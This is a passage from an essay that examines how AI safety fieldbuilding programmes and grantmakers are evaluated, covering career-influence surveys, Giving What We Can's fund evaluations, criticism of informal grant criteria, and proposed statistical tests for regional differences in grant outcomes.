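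The survey also seems to challenge an assumption behind hits-based giving. The funder had thought it plausible that a few efforts would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The highest-scoring of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. But this scoring method hides very large differences, because no respondent could give an influence more than 10 points, even if it had changed their whole career. The list also contained only influences that the funder already thought important enough to ask about.

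### Seven people from a European summer camp

The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal, who now works on Coefficient Giving's fieldbuilding team, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), which encourages more people to start and run training programmes, events and groups. Without a list to choose from, 60% of respondents named something the team was funding as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity.

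Seven of the 329 respondents (about 2%) named ESPR, a respectable number for a camp that began with about 20 students. Most other programmes had similar numbers. Seven respondents named the machine learning bootcamps run by Redwood Research in Berkeley, and six named MATS. Differences of one or two people are not meaningful, and the comparison with MATS also favours ESPR because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was very new.

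The funder hasn't published how many of the camp's former students it invited, so the figure isn't a success rate. It also doesn't show whether these seven would have entered the field anyway. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, went to ESPR at 17 or 18 and includes it in a list of important influences that Bergal published separately from the survey. He credits it with giving him ideas about ambition and clear thinking and introducing him to people in the community. But he had discovered LessWrong and effective altruism at 14, and after the camp he joined a group at Cambridge, had a call with 80,000 Hours and did three internships. He had expected to go into finance, and any one of these steps might have been enough to change his mind, or all of them might have been necessary. Bergal also says she cherry-picked the people whose stories she used.

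The 60% figure needs even more caution. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and respondents may have thought of programmes the team funded because they knew who was asking. Suppose the team found 30% of respondents through programmes it funded, and 90% of those named one. The overall figure would then be 60% even if only 47% of the other respondents named one. The team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

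A larger problem is that both surveys mainly reached people who were already in the field or likely to enter it. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 results were primarily data about success stories. They show very little about people who started toward a career in the field and left, or who might have joined under other conditions.

A survey of researchers would give the same score to a summer camp that added ten AI safety researchers to the field and one that reduced their number by ten, if each had led ten students into the field. For example, two camps might each teach 200 students, ten of whom become AI safety researchers because of the camp. At the first camp, the other 190 do whatever they would have done anyway. At the second, 20 students who would have become researchers dislike the people they meet and choose other careers, so the field ends up with ten fewer researchers than it would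 have had without the camp. Nicole Ross raised a similar worry about AI Safety Camp in 2019.

The survey would give the same score to a camp that produced ten researchers from 2,000 students, at perhaps ten times the cost. To measure the effect of a programme, a reviewer has to start with everyone who took part. Arb Research did this for three of the AI Safety Camps. A reviewer could do the same for the first three years of ESPR, which had about 100 students if the camp filled its places. Most of them are now in their mid to late twenties, old enough for their choice of career to be informative.

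### What Giving What We Can checked

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* assessed grantmakers rather than grantees. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, wanted to know whose judgement its donors could rely on. It spent about ten working days of researchers' time on each organisation, including planning and discussion.

Giving What We Can recommended the Long-Term Future Fund because the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to spend more money well. It also found that the fund needed to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasons it recorded for grants, and to answer applicants faster. It thought both problems came mainly from the rapid growth in applications.

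The fund's internal records were weak, and its published explanations had also become shorter by then. If a manager didn't write down what a grant was supposed to achieve, whoever handles the renewal application will struggle to judge whether the grant succeeded. This is a bigger problem for a grantee in Warsaw than for one whose work the managers hear about informally.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes a second evaluation in much more detail. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, and this fund let ordinary donors contribute. Giving What We Can had proposed the fund in 2022 and written its public reports. It gave up the reporting role partway through the evaluation to reduce the conflict of interest, though it and Longview were still part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

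Townsend and a colleague saw some private material on every grant the fund had made, and nearly the full reasoning for several. They also saw the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, its list of advisers, its questionnaires for grantees and its internal description of how it makes grants. Longview had removed sensitive details from some of the documents. The researchers saw only one proposal that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then rejected.

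The retrospectives mostly checked whether the reasoning behind grants was sound. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, collected references, considered what would happen without the money, and made later funding depend on the first year's performance. Townsend found no significant gaps in the argument for the grant, but lacked the expertise to test its main premises and had to trust Longview and its advisers on those.

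For one other grant, several years old and not from this fund, the researchers also compared the outcome with Longview's predictions. Using public information, they found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview had not fully assessed those predictions in its own follow-up documents. One successful grant is weak evidence about the rest, especially when the researchers already knew the grantee well. Open Philanthropy's study of hundreds of its own forecasts is much stronger evidence of how well a funder's staff can predict results.

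Longview told Townsend that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. This is a sensible way to limit the work, since the results can still affect a decision. However, forecasts were an optional part of Longview's investigations, and some grants had none to check.

The evaluation also provides rare evidence on whether funders' private reasoning is better than their public explanations. In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning for one of the fund's grants, it covered possible harms or the case against the grant. The public reports left these out, and Townsend accepted that Giving What We Can, which wrote the reports, was largely to blame. The fund was therefore more careful than it looked in public. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that Coefficient Giving's reviews are also better than its short entries suggest.

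Neither evaluation's published findings compare grantees by region. Townsend was surprised by how many experts Longview could call on, and considered this network a strength. The network's value in assessing a proposal from Singapore depends on whether anyone in it knows the applicants or the local institutions. Readers can't check this because the full list of advisers is confidential.

The researchers found no clear reason to prefer either fund, and they split their own grants equally between the two. They also knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks. These conclusions are useful to donors, but they are much weaker than a finding that the grants had worked.

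### Starting again in 2026

Both recommendations are now out of date. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, and Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund after a last round of grants in late 2026. Giving What We Can doesn't think its favourable view of the Long-Term Future Fund carries over to that fund's successor, EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, because the new fund has new, full-time managers and a somewhat different remit. It considers the old managers' seed grant to the new fund a good sign, and expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027, once there are enough grants to review.

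Giving What We Can would have preferred to complete several new evaluations in 2026, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It approached eight candidates, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. Donors therefore have no up-to-date outside assessment of an AI safety fund from Giving What We Can for now. Some of the candidates are probably too new to evaluate, and the lack of evaluations doesn't show that any of them wanted to avoid scrutiny.

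### Do the evaluators know enough about other kinds of philanthropy?

Most of the assessors had ties to the people or programmes they assessed, as Arb's directors did to AI Safety Camp. Such assessors understand the work and can access private documents, but they are also likely to share the funders' assumptions, for example that a promising European researcher should move to London or Berkeley.

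Critics make a similar complaint about the grantmakers. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found a few who had worked at ordinary charities, but nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. He was not neutral, because all five funders had declined to support his group, which then had to stop work. But he sent the funders a draft to correct before publishing, and invited readers to tell him about anyone he had missed.

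He had previously helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. Independent judges scored each application against written criteria, each worth a fixed number of points, and anyone could see the results. He thought AI safety funders should do something similar, while remaining free to overrule the scores if they explained why. Without written criteria, he argued, evaluators can drift towards projects that appeal to them personally, and applicants can't tell what they need to show. He also doubted that grantmakers could learn much from experience, because the outcome they care about most is whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and they may not find out in time.

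Several grantmakers disagreed. One feared that explicit targets would encourage groups to do useless work to meet them, such as arranging hundreds of meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he knew of no well-functioning fund with formal criteria, and that his fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

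At the Long-Term Future Fund, a lead evaluator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average reached a threshold, which was between 2 and 2.5 for most of the fund's history and later rose to 2.9. But a single score doesn't show whether a manager was impressed by the plan, the applicant's past work or a friend's recommendation.

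The critic is right that conventional foundations have useful methods, but he should not expect all of them to transfer easily. An official can count how many people a shelter housed, but there is no equivalent measure for a theoretical paper on AI. He also did not show that grantmakers with experience elsewhere had chosen better AI safety projects. Townsend's account suggests that at least one of the five funders already considers most of the criteria a good list would contain, though not consistently.

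Written criteria could help or harm distant applicants. Giving points for completed projects would reward a group in Prague for its past work even if no evaluator had met its members, and Sempere's review suggests that such experience is a good sign. But giving points for a reference from a well-known laboratory would formalise the advantage people in the hubs already have. Experienced grantmakers from European or Asian foundations might notice such problems sooner. They would also know things that staff in California may not, such as how German charities work or which universities in Manila have good mathematicians.

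### Which methods could detect a regional difference

These assessments all found that many of the grants and programmes achieved something, but they all have the least information about failures. Sempere couldn't find out what happened to six grants, the surveys left out most people who had turned away from the field, and Townsend saw only one rejected proposal in detail. These methods therefore miss the evidence needed to show whether distant projects fail more often, or whether evaluators just lose track of them more often.

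A larger version of Sempere's review could detect a large difference in success rates between grants to people in continental Europe and Asia and other grants. Suppose a tenth of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 or so grants, or 82, went to people in those regions. If 40% of these grants succeeded, compared with 60% of the others, a review of every grant would have about a 94% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical test. If 50% of these succeeded instead, the chance would be only about 40%. In the two rounds that Sempere reviewed, about five grants had a European connection, so even the larger difference would amount to one extra failure.

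The reviewers would need to contact grantees directly, in their own language where possible, or they might measure only how easy the results were to find in English. One forum user suggested a low-effort way to start, in which the fund could automatically send all grantees the goals from their applications, ask how well they had met them, and check a random sample of the answers to encourage honesty. Grantees who have moved on to other work may not reply, so the fund would also have to report how many did not respond in each region.

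The surveys would need to start from full lists of participants, because adding a question about country wouldn't show how many people each programme had failed to influence. A researcher could then compare ESPR with SPARC, the American camp it copied, which took students of a similar age and ability. The two camps might still attract different people, and students in California have more opportunities to enter the field afterwards.

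Giving What We Can could use its access to private files to test whether funders investigate distant applicants as carefully as nearby ones, which the other methods can't do. Its researchers could take 20 investigations of each kind, remove names and places, and ask somebody to rate how thorough they were. They would have to compare grants of similar size, since Longview tended to write more about larger ones. If the investigations of European and Asian applicants were consistently thinner, that would be evidence of weaker scrutiny, even if the grants had done well. The evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund planned for 2027 could include a small version of this test if the fund has made enough grants outside the hubs by then.
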